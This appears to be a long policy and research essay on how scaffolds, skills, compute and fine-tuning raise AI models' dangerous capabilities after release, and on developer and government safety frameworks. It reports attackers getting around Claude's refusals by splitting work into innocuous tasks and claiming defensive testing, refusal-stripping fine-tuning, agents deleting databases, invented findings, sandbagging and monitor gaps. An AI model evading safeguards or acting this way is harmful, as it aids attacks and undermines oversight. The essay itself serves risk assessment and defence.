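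The average gain is the useful figure for most products, but it can mislead about risk, because serious harm may take only one capable person. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-picked skills as an upper bound rather than a realistic condition. That is reasonable for a typical user, but a determined user can hand-pick skills and keep improving them. The best result in a study may therefore be below what a skilled user could achieve.

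Users can make up for some lack of expertise by patiently testing recipes. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which started from 98 public skills for software work, found that only a few helped. The best added 17.7 points and the worst subtracted 17.0. Suppose a user has ten skills to choose from, where one adds 18 points, one lowers the score by 17 and eight do nothing. Picking one at random gains a tenth of a point on average, while testing all ten and keeping the best gains 18.

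However, if the pass rate without a skill is 40%, a user needs about 60 runs with the skill and 60 without to distinguish an 18-point gain from chance with reasonable confidence. This takes little effort if a program can check each result in seconds, but not if each check takes a week in a laboratory. A user who understands the subject can reject most bad skills by reading them, and so needs fewer tests.

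Averages over tasks can hide large gains from skills, just as they can with scaffolds. Expert-written skills raised the pass rate on a SkillsBench task about detecting network intrusions from zero to 81.5%, about five times the average gain. That task is defensive, but a dangerous one could show the same pattern.

But the people best able to write or choose a skill may need the model least. A hydrologist who can write the flood procedure could probably do the analysis without an agent, though the agent may still save time or let the hydrologist do much more of this work. Once an expert publishes a good skill, people with less knowledge can use it if they or their agents can find it.

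### Would better search close the gap?

Better search can bring the average user much closer to the skilled user if the right skill is public. *Skill-Venus* (Dai, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, let agents search 965,000 skills whenever they needed help during a task. On its benchmark of 250 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash earned 43.6% of the available points without skills, 85.6% when researchers supplied the right ones and 83.9% when it searched for them itself. Searching produced 96% of the gain that the supplied skills did. For the other two models, it produced about 80% of that gain.

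The benchmark favors this result, because its creators generated the tasks from skills in the pool and kept only tasks on which the skills helped. On SkillEval-v1, another team's set of 100 tasks, search achieved 37% to 63% of the possible gain. In both tests, the pool contained the right skills. Scores generally fell as the pool grew from 50,000 to 965,000 skills, so a larger public collection can make a good skill harder to find.

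Specialized search technology accounted for little of the gain. With ordinary keyword search, DeepSeek still scored 81.4% on the first benchmark. Agents that can search during a task may therefore close much of the gap without a better search engine.

Better ranking might also help. Cheng and colleagues had a language model list the operations each task required and score public skills by how many of those operations they supported. Choosing the highest-scoring skill raised pass rates by 4 to 6 percentage points over choosing the one ranked most relevant. That is only three or four more successes in 69 runs, which is weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

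If search keeps improving, almost everyone with the same model could get the gain that only skilled users get today. A tester who measures what average users can do now would then underestimate what they can do a year later, even if nobody invents a new technique.

Search can't find a recipe that nobody has published, though. When Liu and colleagues removed the expert-written skills from the pool, even adapting the remaining ones to the task didn't help Claude. Agents that learn from practice might fill some of these gaps, but until they do, users with good private recipes keep their advantage. People who want to cause harm have a reason to keep theirs private, so the recipes that produce the largest gains may not appear in public collections.

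## When does extra capability become extra danger?

Better elicitation adds to expected harm only when several conditions hold together. The gain has to be on a task that can do damage. Making a model better at building pivot tables, for example, adds no danger, however large the gain. The gain also has to reach someone who wants to do that damage, or an agent whose mistakes could cause it, and it has to remove an obstacle that was holding them back. Defenders can often use the same know-how, so the gain adds to harm only to the extent that they fail to keep up.

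The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. A benchmark score is mostly evidence about the chance of success, but a small change in that chance can cause a large change in the number of attempts.

### Gains near a threshold

Imagine a criminal with time for 1,000 attempts at a fraud. Each attempt costs $1,000 in computing, labor and risk, and each success brings in $20,000. The attempts are profitable on average only if more than 5% succeed, and the criminal makes none if they would lose money. The table shows what happens when a better scaffold adds 2 percentage points to the success rate.

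| Success rate | Average profit per attempt | Successful frauds |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 4% | From −$600 to −$200 | 0 before and after |
| From 4% to 6% | From −$200 to $200 | From 0 to 60 |
| From 40% to 42% | From $7,000 to $7,400 | From 400 to 420 |

The same gain adds no frauds in the first case, 60 in the second and 20 in the third. A cheaper scaffold can also make fraud profitable without raising the score. If each attempt cost $500, the break-even success rate would fall to 2.5%, and a 4% success rate would be profitable.

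Real attackers have different costs and aims, so across a population, danger rises gradually with capability instead of all at once. It still rises fastest where many people are close to the point at which an attack becomes worthwhile.

Attacks with many steps have a similar threshold. If ten steps must all succeed, raising the reliability of each from 30% to 40% only brings the chance of a complete attack to about 0.01%. Raising it from 80% to 90% increases that chance from 11% to 35%. Scores on short tasks can therefore improve for a long time with little effect on complete attacks, and then success at complete attacks can rise quickly. This happens sooner for an expert who can fix the steps the model gets wrong.

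### Security exercises

The best measurements of how elicitation changes a dangerous skill come from cybersecurity. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model with a small budget and no outside help. The study tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model from 2024, on capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high school students. In these exercises, the solver has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text.

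The original agent solved 58% of the test exercises in one try. The best method within a budget of 8 GPU-hours (less than $36) was to have the model rewrite its own task prompt after each failure. This raised the success rate to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

Part of the gain came from trying again. The baseline score is based on one try per exercise, while the improved score counts an exercise as solved if any of several tries succeeds. If all the exercises were equally hard and the tries were independent, a second try alone would raise 58% to 82%. Repetition helps less than that because real exercises differ in difficulty. Rewriting the prompt worked better than repetition alone.

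The 40% figure shouldn't be applied to current models, which are far stronger than the 2024 model tested, but Wei and colleagues' explanation for the gain is more durable. In much of cybersecurity, success is easy to check because an attacker either gets the hidden text or doesn't. A program can run many tries, discard the failures and learn from the successes without an expert judging each one. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 33 of its own successful runs, and it improved on exercises it hadn't seen. Attackers can also use money from successful attacks to help pay for the computing.

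This kind of improvement works best when the attacker can return to the same starting point. Someone who has copied a program to their own computer can attack the copy as often as they like. But a live system may alert its owner or lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker may get only one good try. The attacker can still practice elsewhere first, but Wei and colleagues found that such preparation tends to need more computing, so a small amount of computing produces less improvement.

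Results from 2026 show that newer models also gain from larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many individuals could afford. As an illustration, AISI describes a model whose success rate rises from 5% to 30% with a larger budget, which could take it past a level that a risk assessment treats as dangerous.

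Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the last. But in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models tested on 71 security exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, the highest budget tested. AISI also reports that with fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

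We can learn more from these studies about budgets than about scaffolds. AISI couldn't measure precisely how much of its result came from the scaffold's design and how much from the model. An attacker can't always replace one long run with many short ones. On the non-security benchmarks in the later study, separate attempts helped least on tasks where the environment keeps the results of the agent's earlier steps.

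### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which are probably better than most attackers'. They first trained the larger version of the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It then refused almost none and had lost no ability. They trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a browser and a terminal.

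Biology scores rose substantially on several tests, partly because the modified model no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the human expert baseline. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

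In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The improvement on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, such as having the model propose several actions and choose the best, added no more than 4 points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but would struggle to hide them on a live system.

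The modified version of gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The study also acknowledges that its scaffolds were simple, with little more than a browser or a terminal. Earlier research had found that scaffolds can do better if they keep track of the work and divide it among several agents. This limitation matters because the model failed in ways that a scaffold can sometimes fix. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. In the image-editing task, a simple timeout message fixed such a problem for Kimi K3. The study is therefore a strong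 test of what further training could add, but only a weak one of what outsiders' scaffolds could.

Its conclusion also depends on the comparison with other models. The researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same training, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

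Wei and colleagues found a much larger gain with a tiny fraction of the computing, but the two results are compatible. Their exercises were easier, and their best result allowed repeated tries. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent before the study began, so further training had less to add.

### Outsiders' scaffolds in real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how outsiders built an attack system around a released model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude Code and MCP tools to target about 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group's scaffold divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to copies of Claude, recorded the results and moved on to the next stage. Anthropic estimates that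 the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

The group mostly used ordinary open-source security programs and wrote code mainly to connect them to the model, so the campaign is a clear example of a gain without new weights or new attack software. But the scaffold also helped the group get around Claude's refusals, because each small task looked legitimate by itself and the operators claimed to be doing defensive testing. We can't tell how much of the group's success came from better elicitation and how much from avoiding refusals.

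Claude's errors hindered the operators, who had to check its claims because it overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. We also have no comparison with what the group could have done without AI, and a state-backed group could presumably have broken into some of these organizations anyway. The evidence that the scaffold saved labor and let the group attack more targets at once is stronger than the evidence that it made any one intrusion possible.

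In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared this campaign with others by giving a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The espionage group scored 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques from a standard catalog, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. They conclude that the scaffold set this group apart.

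That conclusion rests mainly on one campaign. The score also includes Anthropic's own judgment of how much the model contributed, so it isn't an independent measure of harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise. Most of the 832 accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software, and only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

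Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company found that the espionage group's way of working had by then spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including people working alone. Anyone can now download public frameworks that provide much of the same scaffold. The report is some of the best available evidence that dangerous know-how can spread within a year. However, the company chose the most notable cases, and the report doesn't show who copied whom, so several groups may have developed similar scaffolds independently.

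In one of the new cases, a Russian espionage group had automated much of its phishing with Claude Code skills, and its operators stepped in mainly to revise them. These skills use the same kind of written instructions as the flood-detection skill, which shows how easily the format can serve a harmful purpose. In another case, criminals who had found a way into one AI company tried similar techniques on about thirty others in about four days. An attacker who gets only one try at each system can still make many tries if there are enough similar systems.

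Only one case of misuse in the report involved Anthropic's strongest models, where someone copied a model's outputs to train another. In the other cases, attackers got more out of models weaker than the best available, so people making safety decisions can't assume that older models stop posing a risk when a new one appears.

### Can older models repeat a newer model's discoveries?

In 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If cheaper models can find the same flaws with better scaffolds, restricting access to one model gives less protection than it seems to.

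AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested this on flaws that Anthropic had credited to Mythos. All eight cheaper models tested recognized the best-known flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. AISLE runs its own system for finding and fixing flaws, which gives it an interest in showing that the system matters more than the model.

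*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the researchers showed the models which code to examine and hinted at what to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* adds that the models recognized the flaw in all 18 cases where it was present but also raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 where it was absent. At that rate, a search through 1,000 pieces of code, only one of which had a flaw, would produce about 666 false alarms along with the real one.

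A scaffold could reduce this problem by searching the code systematically and testing each suspected flaw. AISLE's results suggest that many models can recognize a flaw once someone points them to it. Whether an older model can find the flaw in a large program depends on how well its scaffold searches and tests, which AISLE's test didn't measure.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (April 2026) reported similar results with stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The company concluded that the main building blocks were already publicly available but that making them work reliably was still hard. Vidoc also worked with flaws that had already been published and fixed, so it knew what there was to find. A fairer test would give the older and newer models the same unexamined software, the same budget and the best available scaffolds, and count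 the real flaws each one finds.

### Physical work in biology

A model can test an attack on a copy of a program in seconds, but a biologist may wait days or weeks to learn whether an experiment worked. Each experiment also uses up materials and requires equipment and skilled people. The quick, easy cycle of trying, checking and trying again that improves security agents is therefore mostly unavailable in biology.

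The test results fit this explanation. Wallace and colleagues found that majority voting didn't improve gpt-oss's scores on biology questions. AISI finds that extra computing seems to help most where agents can check their own work, as in programming, security and mathematics.

In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous influenza virus. Anthropic's safeguards blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical, such as data analysis and study design.

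The company attributes the small benefit mainly to the weakness of the models. A stronger model might have helped more, so this case doesn't show that better elicitation can add only a little in biology. The researcher also seemed to have expertise and access to virus samples already, so the case is weak evidence of how much a model could help a novice. The case doesn't show that the researcher intended harm, and the company doesn't allege it.

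Good advice can help more when each try is slow. Suppose an experiment takes a month and has a 10% chance of success. Someone who keeps repeating it will succeed after ten months on average. Advice that raises the chance to 20% cuts that average to five months, though the person still has to do all the laboratory work. The same advice doesn't help someone who has no laboratory.

Weapons development has similar limits. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. A field test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. The physical test slowed the work, but it also gave the group information to use in the next attempt. Withdrawing access to a hosted model doesn't remove what people have already made with it. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without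 Claude.

### Accidents

An agent can also do damage without a malicious user. Stein notes that agents in everyday use have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. They could do this because their tools made changes that were hard to undo. An agent that can only read files and write reports can still mislead readers with its mistakes, but it can't delete anything. Tools that act make up a growing share of downloads, so more mistakes can have direct effects.

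Better elicitation can make each run safer and still lead to more accidents. Suppose a new scaffold cuts an agent's rate of serious mistakes from 2% of runs to 1%. If the owner then uses the agent for 5,000 runs instead of 1,000, the expected number of serious mistakes rises from 20 to 50. The total damage may rise further if the owner also lets the agent work on more important systems.

Accidents happen under different conditions from attacks. An accident requires no intent to harm, so a popular tool with many careful users may cause more accidents than a rarely used one with a few reckless users. Being able to reset the environment helps an attacker practice, but it protects an agent's owner, who can recover a deleted database if there is a good backup.

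Stein warns that many agents run on the same few models, so one faulty update could cause similar errors in many places at once. A widely copied skill with a mistaken instruction could do the same. Tools also give attackers new opportunities. Criminals have tricked other people's agents into leaking private information and sending them cryptocurrency, which is possible only if the agent has a tool for sending things. A user who installs a payment tool for convenience therefore increases what a criminal could gain by deceiving the agent.

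### The balance of attack and defense

Defenders can use the same models, budgets and scaffolds to find flaws before attackers do. They have some advantages, since they can often read the source code, test a complete copy of their system and work openly. AISI used several frontier models to look for flaws in a copy of its own systems. Every model found problems worth fixing, and AISI expects that larger budgets could reveal more. AISLE credits its system with finding 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, software that many internet services use for encryption.

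Defenders can also respond while an attack is under way. Test scores from AISI's small, undefended simulated networks don't reflect this. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested what happens when an AI agent defends the network. AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without a defender, depending on the test, and 0% to 55% of the time with one. In some tests, the best defenses protected every target for as little as $1.31 per session.

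The results varied a lot between networks. In one simulation, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In another, it reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. Monitoring was critical because a defender can't respond to activity it doesn't see. An organization that installs a capable agent but keeps poor records of what happens on its network may gain much less.

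Defenders also need time to fix a flaw after they find it. Suppose attackers and defenders learn about a new technique on the same day. If attackers can use it the next day and an organization needs 30 days to test and install a fix, the organization is exposed for 29 days. After that, attackers can no longer use the flaw against it. The same gain in capability can therefore increase harm for a while and reduce it later.

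Attackers are also becoming faster. Anthropic reports that one criminal group went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuilt it whenever a product did. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new detection rules faster than defenders can write them. If so, defenders will need methods that don't depend on recognizing a particular program, such as watching for unusual behavior.

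The balance between attackers and defenders will probably differ from one organization to another. A large software company has specialists who can choose good skills, check the results and install fixes quickly. A small hospital may have the same model but nobody with time to use it well, and it may depend on old equipment that is hard to update. If attackers can download a ready-made scaffold while many defenders still need experts to set up theirs, the weakest organizations will face more danger even as the strongest become safer.

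Defenders usually need more time in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in days, while a new vaccine takes months or longer to develop, test and distribute. Even if attackers and defenders get the same know-how on the same day, an attacker who has overcome the physical obstacles could keep the advantage for much longer.

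## What do developers and governments do now about later gains?

The large AI developers publish frameworks that explain how they test a model before release and which results would make them add safeguards. The companies write these frameworks themselves and revise them often. Early versions had fixed numerical rules for capability that might turn up after the tests. The companies have since dropped most of those numbers. European officials have put some of the same ideas into a code that developers can sign.

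### How Anthropic's rules have changed

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, had three rules that matter for later gains. Anthropic would use 1% of compute for elicitation, keep a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level, and test again after three months of new techniques. The company lists these rules, and its reasons for replacing them, in the change log of the policy's 2026 version.

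Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, a unit close to compute-equivalent gain that counts better algorithms as well as more computation.

A year later, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of its own rules. One round of tests finished three days late, which gave the testers time to refine their elicitation. Some tests didn't use basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the testers hadn't designed their tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they couldn't predict a buffer with any confidence with their methods. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk.

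Most estimates of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting range from under 2 to about 9, so it is unclear whether one missing technique could use up a sixfold buffer.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed numbers with general requirements. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval between full tests to six months, because the three-month schedule had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

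Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, still covered later gains in some detail. Testers had to show they couldn't get dangerous help from the model even with resources like those of a realistic attacker. They had to test versions without safety training and consider what an attacker could add with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. If Anthropic couldn't show a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

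The standard also required that a model be unlikely to reach the threshold later, "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements." Anthropic defined "widely accessible" as available to a moderately well-funded group without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. The requirement left a safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service. Anthropic admitted that these future effects were very hard to estimate and asked its testers only for informal forecasts.

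That version also had the clearest rule for retesting a released model. A new or existing model would need a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure how much the new methods added.

None of these rules is in the version that took effect in July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but sets no standard for elicitation and no margin. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, so it has to reconsider old models along with new ones. This is an improvement on testing only at release, but Anthropic doesn't have to run new tests on the old models.

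Under Anthropic's policy, only a new model can trigger an extra analysis between reports. Each report covers the situation up to 30 days before its publication, and the next one can come six months later. Suppose outsiders publish a scaffold just after a report's cut-off date, and it makes an old Claude model much better at a dangerous task. Anthropic could wait about seven months before analyzing it and still comply with the policy.

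Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they all have strong protections.

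Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it did so in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause limits the capability that new models would add, but people can still learn to do more with the models they already have.

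### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a more demanding standard for elicitation. OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" and to find out what a capable attacker could get from a model. Its testers are supposed to use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound, because scaffolds and methods keep improving.

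The framework has no numerical margin, however. Its closest equivalent is a rule for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in tests than in real use. If OpenAI can't overcome this with better elicitation, it can base its decision on "a conservative upper bound" of what the model could do. The same approach would make sense when a model performs badly because nobody has found the right scaffold, but that is harder to detect, and the upper bound is harder to set.

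OpenAI will reassess a model already in use if it changes how it offers the model, for example by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. It also promises to watch for better elicitation methods and to review its tests as needed, though OpenAI itself decides when a review is needed.

The pace of releases is another difficulty. OpenAI says in the same framework that it now releases models so often that it needs tests it can run at scale, checked by occasional deeper investigations. Automated tests are good at repeating a known measurement, but they are less likely to produce something like the pivot-table skill, which depended on a person who knew where models went wrong.

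The April 2025 revision also removed a limit on releases. As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk." It can now release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Some safety experts praised the revision for its clearer risk categories, while others were worried by it.

This change affects how much later gains matter. Below the High threshold, OpenAI relies on an inability argument, which a better scaffold can undermine. Above the threshold, OpenAI relies on safeguards, so further gains matter less as long as the safeguards hold. Gains become important again near the next threshold, "Critical", for which OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

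OpenAI has already had to apply that higher threshold. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evidence and tests had put Astra at that level. This meant that "with the right tools and access" the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

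This definition includes the tools, so OpenAI is rating the model together with what people might connect to it. That is a better basis for a release decision than the bare model's score. The case also shows that a judgment can change within weeks as testers do more work, even before the public has access.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 it replaced those intervals with regular tests at times it chooses. Testers give the model scaffolds like those people will probably build. They also set an alert level below the dangerous one, so that a model should trigger the alert before it could become dangerous between two rounds of testing. If progress speeds up, the company can test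 more often or lower the alert level.

### Laws and official guidance

The most detailed official text on later gains is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, match the abilities of likely attackers, and test the model with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use. They must also keep a safety margin in case their elicitation was weak or the model's capabilities improve after the assessment. The Code doesn't set the size of this margin, so each developer has to choose and defend its own.

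Signatories must update their risk assessment when they have reason to think it no longer holds. Reasons could include new tools, more computing time for each answer and serious incidents. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and the ways it can act haven't changed since the last report. A developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a new public scaffold counts as such a change, since the weights are the same but the model can now do more.

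The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters most for later gains, because officials could test an old model with a new scaffold without waiting for the developer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers decide how to handle later gains. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A better scaffold found by users doesn't modify the model, so it doesn't trigger a new report. Developers must report incidents too, but these are mostly harms that have happened or cases where a model deceives its developer, so a dangerous technique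 that nobody has used yet usually wouldn't count. New York's RAISE Act, which starts on January 1, 2027, takes the same general approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Since the state laws depend on the companies' own frameworks, a company that weakens its framework also weakens its obligations under those laws, although California requires it to publish and explain the change. Companies also keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to California and EU requirements, and Anthropic covers such requirements outside its scaling policy.

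The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on misuse risk in January 2025. It advises developers to consider what attackers could do with the model, and to leave a safety margin between the estimated risk at release and the level they will accept. It recommends a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks.

| Text | Elicitation before release | Margin for later gains | What prompts a new look at a released model |
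|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No set standard | None stated | A report every 3 to 6 months on all public models |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Best available scaffolds, few refusals | No number, but results count as a lower bound | A major change in how OpenAI offers the model, or better elicitation methods if OpenAI thinks they matter |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Scaffolds that people will probably build | An alert level below the dangerous one | Regular tests, more frequent if progress speeds up |
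| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | State of the art, matched to likely attackers | Required, with no number | Material changes, serious incidents, and usually six months for the most capable models |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer's own published method | None set | Mainly a substantial modification of the model |
| NIST draft guidance (January 2025) | Matched to likely attackers | Recommended, with no number | Evidence of misuse |

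### What developers do in practice

Anthropic's recent decisions suggest that it now handles uncertainty mostly by keeping safeguards. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic held its judgment about the model's role in developing novel weapons "with some uncertainty," so it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5. This provides an unquantified safety margin, because the filters will already be in place if a user later finds a better way to elicit biological knowledge.

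With this approach, the filters may block biologists' harmless questions. The approach also depends on the filters working, unlike an argument that the model lacks the ability to cause harm.

Anthropic did something similar for AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it also said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore wrote a sabotage risk report as though the question were still open. As models get closer to a threshold, the same amount of unmeasured capability is more likely to push them over it, so developers have to rely more on safeguards.

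Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists limits of its own argument, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities (abilities to do harm without being noticed) than the company believes. This concern is mainly about a misaligned model inside the company, not a user with a new scaffold. But either could weaken the argument, because it rests partly on testers having failed to elicit some capabilities.

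There are few clear public examples of a developer retesting a released model because outsiders had found a better technique. Regular reports may prompt developers to run such tests without announcing them. The tests may also be rare, because a company has limited testers, its newest model is usually the most dangerous, and a bad result for an old model would create pressure to withdraw a product that customers rely on.

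Outside assessors could check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce study alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on the company's premises. A similar team could test older models with newly published scaffolds, so that the decision to retest would no longer rest with people who have a stake in the product.

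### Do companies test the strongest versions?

A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that most pre-release tests leave out versions that the developer trains specifically for a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon, to find out how well the model can do it. Without testing these versions, companies underestimate what their models could do if someone else trained them that way.

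According to the essay, OpenAI was the only company that had promised such tests, but its public reports contained little evidence that it had run them. OpenAI then narrowed the promise in its 2025 framework. Its testers now work with the same access that users will have, so they fine-tune a model for misuse if OpenAI plans to release the weights, but may not if the model will stay on OpenAI's servers.

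One commenter recalls that people who worked on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 all agreed that the tests would eventually include fine-tuning. He thought they would be "worse than useless" without it, presumably because a reassuring result from a weak test can do more harm than no result.

Another commenter replies that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people later build better scaffolds for it. The former employee agrees, but points out that companies sometimes already have specialized versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. These points are compatible, since a company can test a stronger model it already has even though it can't test scaffolds that haven't been built.

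The case for task-specific training is weaker for a hosted model without a fine-tuning service. Its users can't change the weights, so a specially trained version shows what someone could do with stolen weights rather than what customers can do. It can still help estimate later gains. If heavy training adds almost nothing on a dangerous task, there may be little unused ability for a scaffold to bring out. But this inference is unreliable, because a scaffold can supply things that training doesn't.

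OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before releasing the weights. The study met the critics' main demand but used simple scaffolds, which shows why that demand is incomplete. A test of the strongest version needs both heavy training and good scaffolds, and the testers need to report the budget and scaffold so that others can judge what they left untried.

### What a developer can notice after release

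A developer that hosts a model can see its inputs and outputs. In 2024, Anthropic described a plan to monitor this text in layers. Fast classifiers, models trained to recognize dangerous content, would check prompts and answers as they appeared. A small model would then scan conversations more thoroughly and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. If someone had found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic would adjust its instructions to the model and retrain the classifiers, with people deciding the difficult cases.

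Such monitoring is expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. It also fails when a company forgets to apply it everywhere. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Any safety argument that relies on filters has to allow for mistakes like this as well as for clever attackers.

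Monitoring for harmful content can miss gains in capability. A classifier can flag a request about a dangerous virus, but a better scaffold may send hundreds of ordinary messages asking the model to check a result or try again. The espionage group that used Claude Code divided its work in this way. To notice a gain in capability, a developer would have to look for changes in what agents accomplish, such as a sudden increase in the length of tasks that one group of users completes. That requires following whole projects instead of single messages, which raises more serious privacy questions.

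Public tool registries provide a different kind of warning. Stein tracked tools for financial transactions as part of a pilot monitoring project with the UK government's financial authorities. A regulator who sees many new payment tools can ask who uses them and what limits they have, possibly months before banks encounter them in large numbers. Stein suggests monitoring crime in the same way. For example, a sharp rise in downloads of a password-guessing tool would be a sign of growing criminal capability.

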